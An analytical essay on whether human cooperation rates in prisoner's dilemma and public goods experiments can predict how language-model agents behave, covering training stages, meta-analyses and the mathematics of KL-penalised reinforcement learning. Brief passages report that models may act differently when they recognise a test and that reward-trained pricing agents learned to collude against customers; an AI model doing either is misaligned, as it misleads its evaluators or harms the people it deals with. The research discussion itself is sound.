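# Can cooperative patterns in human data predict the behaviour of artificial agents?

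## The question, the games and how machine agents learn from people

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row. The colleagues often cooperated, and so have people in experiments since then.

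Computer programs now play it as well. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, after training on a vast amount of writing, much of it by people. Companies increasingly use such models as agents that negotiate, buy or settle disputes on someone's behalf. If the writing reflects people's habits, the models may have learned the habit of cooperating from it, and seventy years of experiments on people could then be used to predict how machine agents behave.

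Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 language models from seven developers play the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt labelled the two moves with neutral letters, such as J and F, and listed the points: 3 each if both players chose J, 1 each if both chose F, and 5 for F and 0 for J if they chose differently. It also gave the number of rounds and the full history of play. Humans cooperate about 37 per cent of the time in single-round games, a figure that could have been a starting point for predicting the results. The models' cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent (GPT-5 Nano, a small OpenAI model) to 71.5 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6, from Anthropic). A few models matched the human figure almost exactly, but no one could have predicted which ones from that figure alone.

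The comparison is rough because the human rate comes from one round, while the models played ten. The models also faced different partners, which affects how often a player cooperates. The nine strongest played only against fixed programs, while the other sixteen also played each other. The difference in partners probably explains little of the gap, since GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2.1 per cent of the time even immediately after its partner had cooperated.

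A further complication is that the human record contains both people's moves and many textbooks explaining why those moves are mistakes. In a sample reply that Affonso prints, GPT-5 Nano justifies defecting as the "dominant strategy", which is the phrase textbooks use.

### The games

In the table, the first number in each cell goes to player A and the second to player B.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
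|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for A either way, so game theorists call it strictly dominant. B faces the same choice, so two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice.

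The exact numbers can vary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) requires only that a lone defector earn the most, followed by each player under mutual cooperation, each player under mutual defection, and a lone cooperator. For repeated play, theorists usually also require that mutual cooperation give each player at least as much as taking turns to exploit each other. Here, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 a round, while taking turns earns an average of 2.5. A social dilemma is any situation in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

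Repeating the game lets a player punish a partner who defects, but by the standard argument this does not sustain cooperation if both players know how many rounds there are. In the last round of a ten-round game, neither player can be punished later, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, so they have nothing to gain by cooperating then and defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. As Swistak (2025) puts it in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, a repeated game of commonly known length has a single inefficient equilibrium, just like the game played once. Affonso's prompt stated the length, so the theory predicted zero cooperation for all 25 models.

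People do not play as the backward-induction argument predicts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they behave in long games of fixed length much as they do when the length is uncertain, except in the last few rounds. The argument assumes that each player is rational, is sure the other is rational, is sure the other is sure, and so on. It also assumes that each would expect defection next from a partner who has cooperated nine times in a row. *Backward-Induction Arguments* (2022) defends the reasoning for ideal players but stresses that it implies little about ordinary, imperfect ones. The reasoning can fail if a player thinks there is even a small chance that the partner is following tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the other's last move), because cooperating until near the end can then bring a higher payoff. Cooperation in a game of known length therefore does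 not prove that a person or program is kind.

Selfish players can sustain cooperation when they don't know how many rounds the game will last. Suppose another round follows each round with probability *p*, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates earns 3/(1 − *p*) on average. A player who defects now earns 5 in this round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). With these payoffs, cooperation is at least as good whenever *p* is one half or more. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict whether the players will cooperate.

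Four other games recur in the experiments.

- **Public goods game.** Each member of a group decides how much of a starting sum to put into a common pot, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among everyone, contributors or not. A unit put in returns less than a unit to its giver but more than a unit to the group, so giving nothing is dominant although all gain if all give.
- **Trust game.** One player sends any part of a sum to another, the experimenter triples it on the way, and the receiver decides how much to send back. A selfish receiver keeps everything, and a selfish sender who foresees this sends nothing.
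- **Ultimatum game.** One player proposes a division of a sum and the other accepts it or refuses, in which case both get nothing. A selfish responder takes any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer offers as little as possible.
- **Dictator game.** One player divides a sum and the other has no say. Anything the divider gives away cannot be an attempt to avoid refusal.

In all of these games, cooperating means giving up or risking some of one's own payoff to benefit the other player or the group. But the games measure different things, so a percentage from one game does not indicate the percentage in another. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) treats the dictator game as a test of altruism, the ultimatum game as a test of fairness and spite, and the public goods game as a test of cooperation and free-riding.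 The ultimatum and dictator games are not social dilemmas, since the players only divide a fixed sum.

### How an agent learns from people

Developers build a language model in stages, and people enter each stage differently. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, sets out the usual sequence. It begins with text prediction. The developers start from a network with random internal settings and adjust those settings to raise

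Σ log P(next piece of text | the pieces before it),

summed over an enormous body of writing. The result is a base model.

If the next word in some kind of record is "cooperate" 37% of the time and "defect" the other 63%, the model that does best on this score gives the two words probabilities of 0.37 and 0.63. Training on text prediction therefore pulls a model towards the frequencies in what people write, including stories, advice columns and game theory lectures. Nothing ensures that these frequencies match what people do when real money is at stake.

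After base training, developers usually train the model on example answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this as imitation of ideal responses written by people, but other models often write the responses. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a family of models, beginning with up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word-pieces) of general text. The team then used about 2.3 million examples to teach the smaller of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. Many of the questions came from real users, but other language models generated most of the answers, so any human habits in those answers were passed on indirectly. The team had also mixed some instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training, so the distinction between a "base model" and a further-trained one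 is not strict.

Training on ratings changes what the model has to match. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the contrast, an example answer is itself the target, whereas with ratings the target is a ranking of several answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the classic procedure:

1. The model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them.
2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings.
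3. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, makes high-scoring answers more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

A newer method skips the reward model and learns directly from pairs of answers, and developers increasingly use another language model to judge the answers. Ratings record approval, and a rater may well prefer the generous answer from an assistant but still defect when playing for their own money. This stage could therefore push a model's cooperation rate well away from the raters' own.

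The last common stage is reinforcement learning on task rewards, in which a program rather than a person checks each answer, for example whether a sum is right or code runs. The reward is a designed objective, meaning a score that developers choose and that training pushes the agent to raise. Human text still matters because it helps set the model's starting point. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares reinforcement learning to a sculptor because it reshapes attempts the model already makes and cannot strengthen one that never occurs. Whether a habit of cooperating learned by imitation survives this stage depends on which behaviour earns a high reward.

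The order of the training stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026) followed two model families: Apertus, whose developers applied reinforcement learning before one form of training on preferences, and OLMo 2, whose developers applied it afterwards. The developers of Olmo 3 trained three lines of models from a single base model: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that went straight to reinforcement learning with no example answers. Because all three share the same base training, that training alone cannot explain a difference in how they play. Such a check is seldom possible with commercial models. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Fable 5 as a proprietary mix of public internet material, public and private datasets and synthetic data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it people wrote.

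An agent trained on reward alone, by contrast, starts with no human data, tries actions, and repeats those that earn reward. Affonso points to experiments in which simple programs of this kind set prices for competing sellers and learned to collude, although nobody had programmed them to. Collusion is cooperation between the sellers, at the customers' expense. Machines can evidently learn to cooperate without copying people, so a machine's cooperation is not in itself evidence that anything carried over from human data.

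### Rate, response pattern and spread

"Carrying over", or transfer, could refer to the cooperation rate, the response pattern or the spread. The cooperation rate is the share of choices that are cooperative in a stated game against stated partners. The response pattern is how that rate changes with the partner's past moves, the length of the game, the stakes or the threat of punishment. The spread is how much individuals differ. Agents could match people on one of these but not the others.

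Two hypothetical villages have a hundred people each. In Ashford, forty people always cooperate and sixty never do. In Birley, everyone cooperates with probability 0.7 after a partner has cooperated and 0.1 after a partner has defected.

| | Ashford | Birley |
|---|---|---|
| Rate when partners cooperate half the time | 40% | 40% |
| Rate when partners always cooperate | 40% | 70% |
| Rate when partners always defect | 40% | 10% |
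| Individuals' own rates in the first case | 40 people at 100%, 60 at 0% | everyone at 40% |

Ashford and Birley look identical in the first row alone. But friendlier partners would greatly change Birley and not Ashford, and the choice of whom to deal with matters only in Ashford, where it has a large effect.

Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with earlier results from people over 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when partners changed. Microsoft's Phi Mini cooperated 28.0 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 50.0 per cent when partners changed. The averages over the two conditions are close, at about 42 per cent for people and 39 per cent for Phi Mini, even though the two responded in opposite ways to a change of partners.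 The Phi Mini figures are fragile because Gao and Raffo ran a single 100-round game per model in each condition, but they illustrate how easily an average can mislead.

Spread is the difficult one, because it is unclear what counts as an individual machine. Asking one model the same question a hundred times produces a hundred answers from one player. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that each model's answers in a number-guessing game clustered around one or two values, while people's answers ranged widely. It attributed most of the variation from changed settings to noise. The spread across different models can be enormous, as Affonso's range shows, but a marketplace whose agents all ran on one model might have hardly any spread.

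### Predicting people, or predicting machines

Much of the research comparing language models with human players uses the models to predict people rather than the other way round. The economist John Horton proposed treating language models as "computational models of humans" that could stand in for experimental subjects (quoted in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, 2025). In the same tradition, Saxena and colleagues compared language models with decision models, which return probabilities over a fixed list of options instead of writing text. In economic games, the leading decision models came closer to the spread of human answers, while language models were better at predicting the typical answer.

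Results of this kind need care when the aim is reversed and human data are used to predict a machine. One common score compares a randomly drawn answer from the model with one from a person, and the model wins if its answer is more common among people. Suppose 37 per cent of people cooperate and the rest defect. A model that always defects wins 37 per cent of the time, whenever the person drawn cooperates. A second person drawn at random in place of the model would win only 0.63 × 0.37, or 23 per cent of the time, so a machine that never cooperates scores as more typically human than a randomly chosen person.

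The prompts also differ in purpose. Gao and Raffo told each model that it was a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute the best strategy. That is sensible for simulating people, but an agent negotiating a contract will have other instructions, and a forecast has to predict its behaviour under those.

Cecilia Elena Tilli doubts that toy games can support forecasts of how artificial agents will behave. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Tilli notes that the famous games probably appear in the training data, that irrelevant changes of wording shift the models' choices, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Tilli also expects current models' tendencies to come mainly from further training for helpfulness and harmlessness. If that is right, even a close match between people and today's assistants would be weak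 evidence of how later agents trained for other purposes will behave.

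## What human records of cooperation show

Besides the 37 per cent cooperation rate in one-shot (single-round) prisoner's dilemmas, Affonso cites two other common human baselines. People contribute 37.7 per cent of their starting money in public goods games, and 10 to 20 per cent of them still cooperate in the last round of a prisoner's dilemma of known length. All three figures are averages over experiments that differ a great deal, and the 10 to 20 per cent figure fits the underlying data rather badly.

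### Where the averages come from

Affonso takes the 37 per cent figure from Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. In *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) re-examined the 73 games in Mengel's data that people played once or against randomly changing partners. Seven of these games break the ordering of payoffs that defines a prisoner's dilemma, mostly because a lone cooperator earns no less than each player does when both defect. Of the other 66, only 36 make mutual cooperation the best result for the pair as a whole.

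The average depends on which studies are included. In an older meta-analysis, Sally (1995) found an average of 47.4 per cent across 37 studies, with individual rates from 5 to 96.9 per cent. The 37 per cent average therefore reflects which experiments researchers happen to have run, and I would not treat it as a constant of human nature.

The public goods figure comes from a 2003 meta-analysis by Zelmer, which covered 27 studies and 711 groups. It measures money and not people. *Did Cooperation Among Strangers Decline in the United States?*, a meta-analysis of experiments from 1956 to 2017, handles such games the same way:

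 where players could choose an amount, its authors counted the percentage of the starting sum that they gave. An average of 38 per cent therefore does not mean that 38 people in a hundred cooperate.

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), one of Affonso's sources for the last-round figure, re-analysed the raw data of five earlier experiments with 340 people. The games lasted between two and ten rounds, and most people played several of them, with a new partner each time. In people's first game, last-round cooperation ranged from 10 to 37 per cent across eleven versions of the game. In their final game, it was 12 per cent or less in nine versions, and 23 and 27 per cent in the other two. Embrey and colleagues also ran a new experiment in which each person played thirty games. Last-round cooperation averaged 8.0 per cent over the first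 fifteen games and 3.6 per cent over the last fifteen. Affonso's "10 to 20 per cent" is therefore too low for many groups of beginners and too high for most groups of experienced players.

With experience, people learned to cooperate until a late round and then stop. In the new experiment's most favourable eight-round game, first-round cooperation rose from 80 to 88 per cent between the two halves of the session, while last-round cooperation fell from 9 to 3 per cent. With more practice, people tended to stop cooperating earlier. This is the unravelling that backward induction predicts, but it was very slow and may never be complete.

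### Types of cooperator

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, asked each participant in a public goods game how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, which gave each person's whole response pattern rather than a single choice. According to the summary in Mellacher (2020), *Cooperation in the Age of COVID-19*, about 30 per cent were pure free riders, who give nothing whatever the others do. The rest were willing to cooperate to some extent, especially if others did. Economists use the term "conditional cooperators" for people who cooperate as long as others do.

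Conditional cooperators differ in how they respond to the return on what they give. Fischbacher, Schudy and Teyssier (2012) varied how much givers got back for each unit they put in the pot. About 17 per cent of the conditional cooperators gave more when their return was high and less when it was low, 27 per cent reacted to only one of the two changes, and 25 per cent changed their giving in the same direction both times.

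In the prisoner's dilemma, too, cooperation depends heavily on what people expect. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* asked players to predict their partner's move. In its one-shot results, participants cooperated while expecting defection in only 1.5 per cent of decisions among the less altruistic and 2.8 per cent among the more altruistic. In *People punish defection, not failures to conform to the majority*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) varied how often the partners cooperated. When the partners could not punish, participants' cooperation closely followed the partners' rate.

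A single cooperation rate therefore describes a person poorly. A conditional cooperator among free riders soon looks like a free rider, and a selfish player may cooperate for a while to keep a partner cooperating. Embrey and colleagues describe an unusually long experiment by Mao and others that helps to distinguish conditional cooperators from selfish players. In it, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over twenty weekdays. Cooperation mostly settled by the end of the first week, and about 40 per cent of the players never defected first, even when this substantially reduced their payoffs.

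### What raises and lowers the rate

Gächter and colleagues tested how payoffs affect cooperation with eight one-shot games. Mutual cooperation always earned 500 points, and they varied the other payoffs separately. Everyone had to answer questions about the payoffs correctly before choosing, so misunderstanding cannot explain much of the cooperation. Students cooperated between 28 and 49 per cent of the time, depending on the game, and online workers between 40 and 60 per cent. When another 1,609 online workers each played only one of the games, the rates were between 47 and 64 per cent.

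Researchers disagree somewhat about which payoffs matter. Mengel found that risk, meaning what a cooperator loses if the partner defects, best explained the differences between one-shot games. In LSE Business Review, Mengel gives the example of a television show in which two finalists choose to split or steal a jackpot. A player whose opponent steals gets nothing either way, so splitting carries no risk, and contestants split surprisingly often. But defection isn't strictly dominant in that show. When Gächter and colleagues kept only the games in Mengel's data that meet both conditions for a standard prisoner's dilemma, the effect of risk shrank by more than four fifths and was no longer statistically significant, although 36 games are too few to rule out an effect. Their own experiments found no clear effect of risk either. A larger gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection raised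 cooperation each time. A greater temptation to defect lowered cooperation only among people who played all eight games and could compare them.

The amount of money at stake also affects whether people cooperate. In *Moral Bargain Hunters Purchase Moral Righteousness When it is Cheap*, the cooperation rate was 32 per cent in a single game for 1,000 yen. Participants also played for three different stakes at once. Those who had refused to cooperate at all in the single game cooperated 71.5 per cent of the time at the lowest of these stakes and 24.5 per cent at the highest. Someone who knew only their choice in the 1,000-yen game would have classed them as free riders.

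The chance of meeting again has a larger effect than any of these. *Predicting Cooperation with Learning Models*, by Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder, assembles data on 232,298 choices by 2,612 people in 161 laboratory sessions, 103 of them from a collection by Dal Bó and Fréchette. In every session, another round followed with a fixed probability *p*. With the payoffs in the previous section's table, cooperation can be an equilibrium once *p* reaches 0.5, but that calculation assumes a certainty about what the other player will do that real players don't have.

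Suppose a player thinks the partner is equally likely to defect always or to cooperate until someone defects. Cooperating on the same terms then earns, on average,

½ · 3/(1 − *p*) + ½ · *p*/(1 − *p*),

while always defecting earns

½ · (5 + *p*/(1 − *p*)) + ½ · 1/(1 − *p*).

The two are equal at *p* = 0.6, so between 0.5 and 0.6 cooperation can be an equilibrium, but someone unsure of the partner should expect to do better by defecting. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found that people cooperated 10.5 per cent of the time where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, 18.6 per cent where it could be but defecting was the better choice under that uncertainty, and 53.6 per cent where cooperating was the better choice.

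Punishment can sustain cooperation among people who would otherwise stop cooperating. In Fehr and Gächter's public goods experiments of 2000, contributions fell round by round until participants could pay to reduce one another's earnings. Contributions then rose, and in groups that stayed together they came close to the maximum. But the effect depends on whom people punish. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) repeated the experiment in sixteen cities. In some, including Athens and Muscat, many participants also punished people who had contributed more than they themselves had, which removed much of the benefit.

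Societies differ in games without punishment too. Henrich and colleagues (2001) ran the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Balliet and Van Lange pooled 212 results on trust and cooperation and also found differences between countries. A "human baseline" drawn mostly from students in rich countries therefore represents those students rather than people in general.

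### Predicting people in new games

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder tried to predict the average cooperation rate in a session from its payoffs, the value of *p* and the number and length of its games, without using any of the choices made in that session. In their model, which has six adjustable numbers, everyone follows the same rule.

The model starts from the margin by which *p* exceeds the point where cooperation becomes a good bet. With the payoffs above and *p* = 0.75, for example, the margin is 0.15. A simulated player opens a game by cooperating with probability

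1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β · margin + experience))).

A player's experience starts at zero. After each game, the model adds an amount proportional to the player's total payoff if the player opened with cooperation, and subtracts it if the player opened with defection. After the opening round, each move depends only on the previous round. In the model, players nearly always cooperate after mutual cooperation, hardly ever after mutual defection, and about a third of the time if their moves differed. The raw data are similar, with people cooperating 96.6 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation and 5.2 per cent after mutual defection.

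With the fitted values (α = −0.268 and β = 1.291), a player with a margin of zero has a 43 per cent chance of cooperating at the start of the first game. In one version of the game, five rounds of mutual cooperation raise that chance to 66 per cent for the next game. It falls to 31 per cent if the player instead exploits a cooperator once and both players then defect for four rounds.

The table gives the typical error of each method in percentage points (the square root of the mean squared error). The right-hand column gives the error on a whole range of unseen margins.

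| Method | New sessions, familiar range | Unfamiliar range |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate for every session | 23 | 30 |
| Straight line based on the margin | 14 | 16 |
| Best machine-learning method | 12 | 15 |
| Learning model | 12 | 13 |

An error of 12 points is about as large as the difference between sessions of the same game, so a better model could explain little more. Sessions differ most when the margin is small. In those games, cooperation ranged from 15 to 70 per cent across the middle 90 per cent of sessions, because luck in a few early encounters can move a small group towards or away from cooperation.

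Forecasts about machines should pass the same test. A forecaster should name the game and the partners, and state a predicted rate before seeing any of the machine's choices. The forecast should be more accurate than guessing one rate for everything, including on kinds of game not used to build it. Predicting 37 per cent for every model and every game is the method in the top row of the table, which is the worst one there even for people.

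Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder estimate that learning during the session accounts for about 88 per cent of the differences between games in people's opening moves in the last game they play. For the first game, their model predicts that raising the margin from 0 to 0.3 lifts cooperation only from 43 to 53 per cent. People thus learn to respond strongly to the chance of meeting again mostly by playing. An agent that begins each game with no memory of earlier ones should therefore be compared with beginners, whose response is much weaker.

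Experience can also make players behave differently from one another. Simulated players who all follow the same rule end up behaving very differently, and some defect constantly even in games that favour cooperation. Adding a second type of player barely improved the predictions. People do also differ from the start. Gächter and colleagues gave students no feedback between eight games, and 25 per cent defected in all eight while 8 per cent cooperated in all eight. But in a long experiment, some of the differences that look like character are probably due to luck with early partners.

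All of this evidence comes from games between two players who see each other's moves without error. When moves sometimes go wrong, people seem to look back more than one round. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder had too few experiments of this kind to test their model on them.

### What people do and what they write

A laboratory record lists the payoffs, the partner's moves and the participant's choice. The stories, advice, moral arguments and lectures that language models learn from are not records of this kind, and how often cooperation appears in them depends on what people find worth writing down.

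Suppose people cooperate in 37 of 100 encounters, and are three times as likely to write about an encounter when they cooperated as when they defected. They will write 111 accounts of cooperation for every 63 of defection, so a reader who counts accounts will conclude that people cooperate 64 per cent of the time. If writers prefer stories of betrayal, the reader will underestimate cooperation instead.

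Written records that favour cooperation may distort the overall rate of cooperation more than the pattern of how people respond to their partners. In the laboratory sessions, people who had just cooperated did so again 96.6 per cent of the time if their partner had also cooperated, and 30.6 per cent of the time if the partner had defected. If cooperative moves are three times as likely as defections to be written down in both cases, the written rates become about 99 and 57 per cent. Both are too high, but they still show that people cooperate less after a partner defects. This depends on the bias being similar in both cases, and it may not be, because cooperating with someone who has just defected makes a better story than returning a partner's cooperation.

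Mellacher's experiment shows how far behaviour can depart from theory. Economics students in Austria learned in a lecture that contributing nothing is the equilibrium of a public goods game, and then played one for points towards their grade. In 2019, between 67 and 76 per cent contributed anyway. In March 2020 the course software displayed "do not invest" as the correct answer to students who had contributed, and two of them switched. The classes had only 14 to 42 players, and the share who contributed fell to 43 per cent in the smallest class, in October 2020. Still, a program trained on the students' choices would have learned the opposite of one trained on the lecture notes.

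People's accounts of their own behaviour are not a reliable substitute for records either. *Do multiple-trial games better reflect prosocial behavior than single-trial games?* (Haesevoets, Van Hiel and colleagues, 2020) compared play in three kinds of social dilemma with people's reports of their donations, commuting and environmental habits. Such studies routinely find only weak relationships between the two. People may overstate their good behaviour, or the games may capture little of life outside the laboratory. If the problem is the games, even a perfect record of laboratory choices might not predict how people cooperate elsewhere, and a machine that matched the record would match people only in the laboratory.

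## What theory says about imitation followed by optimisation

Human writing contains many authors and characters, and a program that learns to predict it well has to tell them apart, so it doesn't learn a single habit of cooperating. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, liken such a program to an author who can write a vast range of characters. In one of their examples, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a story about Linda, who wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job. David secretly wants the job too, and gives her a lukewarm reference. The same model might well have written David as a loyal friend if the story had opened differently.

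A base model's cooperation rate is therefore an average over the speakers that the prompt suggests:

P(cooperate | prompt) = Σ P(speaker | prompt) × P(cooperate | speaker, prompt).

Suppose there are only two possible speakers, a fair dealer who cooperates 64 per cent of the time and a sharp dealer who cooperates 10 per cent of the time. A prompt that makes them equally likely gives a cooperation rate of 37 per cent. A prompt that reads like an exam question in game theory might make the sharp dealer four times as likely as the fair dealer, which would lower the rate to 21 per cent without any change in the model. Developers can use the same effect to turn a base model into a rough assistant. One prompt that Marks and colleagues mention contained fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant, which made another helpful reply the likely continuation.

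In a repeated game, the model's own moves become part of the text it continues. Suppose its chance of cooperating starts at 37 per cent. If it happens to cooperate, the fair dealer becomes the more likely speaker, and the chance of cooperating in the next round rises to 57 per cent. If it happens to defect, the chance falls to 25 per cent. A group of real fair and sharp dealers would show the same averages, but each dealer would already have a character before making any move. The model's opening move is partly chance, and it can determine which character the model plays for the rest of the game.

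### Errors in unfamiliar situations

Good drivers seldom drift towards the edge of the road, so recordings of good driving contain few examples of how to steer back. If a self-driving car learns by copying these recordings, each small error takes it somewhere less familiar, where another error is more likely, and it can slowly leave the road. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) gives this example and treats text prediction as a special case of copying recorded behaviour.

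*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes a standard remedy, DAgger. The learner acts, an expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the developers add those answers to the training data and retrain the learner. For cooperation, this would mean asking people how they would respond to the offers, threats and misunderstandings that machine negotiators produce, few of which occur in laboratory games with students.

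Small errors can do a lot of damage even in familiar situations, because partners react to them. Suppose a machine copies a player who cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects, but the machine also defects by mistake once in a thousand rounds on average. Its partner plays the same strategy without mistakes. One mistake ends cooperation permanently, so the expected share of rounds lost is 0.5 per cent in a 10-round game, 5 per cent in a 100-round game and more than a third in a 1,000-round game. A test on short games would therefore miss nearly all of the damage that the same error rate does in long ones.

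In theory, errors grow fairly slowly when the learner chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as cooperating and defecting. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the total error of simple imitation then grows at most with the square of the task's length, and a change in the training method can sometimes remove the effect of length. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially even in a stable system, unless the expert data cover enough situations.

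In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how errors accumulate in language models. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total of their numbers. All but the smallest models nearly always got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

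Sinha and colleagues then varied the number of errors in the history. Models made more mistakes at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Larger models were just as vulnerable, but reasoning models did not show this effect. If the finding extends to games, one accidental defection could make a model without written reasoning more likely to defect again, even against a forgiving partner. But the experiment tested only arithmetic, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors need not accumulate evenly, because most tokens (words or parts of words) depend little on distant text. Errors in a negotiation may also differ in importance, since one broken promise can end a deal that a clumsy sentence would not affect.

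### Adding a reward

A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. The imitator is the old policy, and reinforcement learning turns it into a new one. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if training only maximises the average reward, the best policy always gives the highest-scoring answer, even if another answer scores almost as well.

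To prevent this, developers can subtract a penalty for departing from the old policy. Designers of agents for the board game Diplomacy have done so to keep play close to that of people. Training then maximises

average reward − β · KL(new, old),

where β is the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the actions that the new policy takes. It is zero if the two policies are identical. The policy that maximises the whole expression is

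new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z,

where Z rescales the results so that they add up to one. Korbak and colleagues read this as a Bayesian update, with the old policy as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

With only two actions, the result is easy to derive. Let *p*₀ be the old probability of cooperating, *p* the new one, and Δ the reward for defecting minus the reward for cooperating. Apart from a constant, training maximises

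−*p*Δ − β[*p* ln(*p*/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))].

At the maximum, the derivative with respect to *p* is zero:

−Δ − β[ln(*p*/*p*₀) − ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *p*₀))] = 0.

Rearranging gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *p*₀/(1 − *p*₀) × exp(−Δ/β).

The new odds of cooperating are the old odds times exp(−Δ/β). A model that starts at the human rate of 37 per cent has odds of 0.37/0.63, or 0.587. If Δ/β is 1, the odds fall to 0.216, a cooperation rate of 18 per cent. The table gives the result for this and two other starting rates.

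| Δ/β | Start at 10% | Start at 37% | Start at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (cooperating earns more) | 45% | 81% | 99% |
| 0 (no difference) | 10% | 37% | 90% |
| 1 | 4% | 18% | 77% |
| 2 | 1% | 7% | 55% |
| 4 | under 1% | 1% | 14% |

Optimisation starts from the human habit, and the sign and size of the reward difference determine how much of that habit remains. The starting rate still matters when the difference is small compared with the penalty. When Δ/β is 4, however, models that began 80 percentage points apart finish 14 points apart, so even a perfect measurement of the human rate would be little help in predicting the result.

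Δ refers to the training reward, which may be unrelated to a game's payoffs. If raters prefer generous answers, Δ is negative and cooperation rises above the human rate. If the reward is the agent's own score, Δ depends on the partners in training. The following three cases differ only in the partner, and all use the same human data, the payoffs in the first section's table, a 75 per cent chance of another round each time, and a β of 2 points. Against a partner who answers any defection by defecting for ever, steady cooperation earns 12 points on average and steady defection 8, so Δ is −4 and the model's cooperation rate rises from 37 to 81 per cent. Against a partner who always cooperates, defecting earns 2 points more in a round and the rate falls to 18 per cent. Against one who always defects, it falls to 26 per cent.

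Optimisation can lower a model's overall cooperation rate while leaving it more cooperative after mutual cooperation than after mutual defection. In the laboratory, people cooperated 96.6 per cent of the time after mutual cooperation and 5.2 per cent after mutual defection. If Δ/β is 2 in every situation, the model's rates are 79 and 0.7 per cent. To reverse the order, Δ/β would have to be at least 6.3 higher after mutual cooperation than after mutual defection. A reward for exploiting trusting partners could create that difference, but a reward for defecting that is the same in every situation could not.

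Optimisation usually does the most damage to the variety of behaviour a model has learned from people. With Δ/β at 4, a model that started at the human rate of cooperation would cooperate about once in a hundred answers. According to *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, a weak penalty makes the target itself narrow, so even perfect training would not preserve the old policy's variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the narrowing to maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts.

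### Does staying close to an imitator keep an agent human-like?

The penalty protects cooperation less than one might expect. Going from 37 per cent cooperation to none adds only ln(1/0.63), or 0.46 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits), to the divergence for that choice. People defect often, so an agent that always defects is only doing something the imitator was already likely to do. As *ARMOR* (2026) explains, this kind of penalty discourages a model from giving answers that were rare under the old policy, but not from dropping answers that were common.

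Over a long game, the penalty per round can become tiny. Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to the speaker being someone who always defects. An agent that always defects then incurs a total penalty of at most ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats, whether the game lasts ten rounds or ten thousand. After a few defections, the imitator predicts more of them, so further defections add almost nothing to the penalty.

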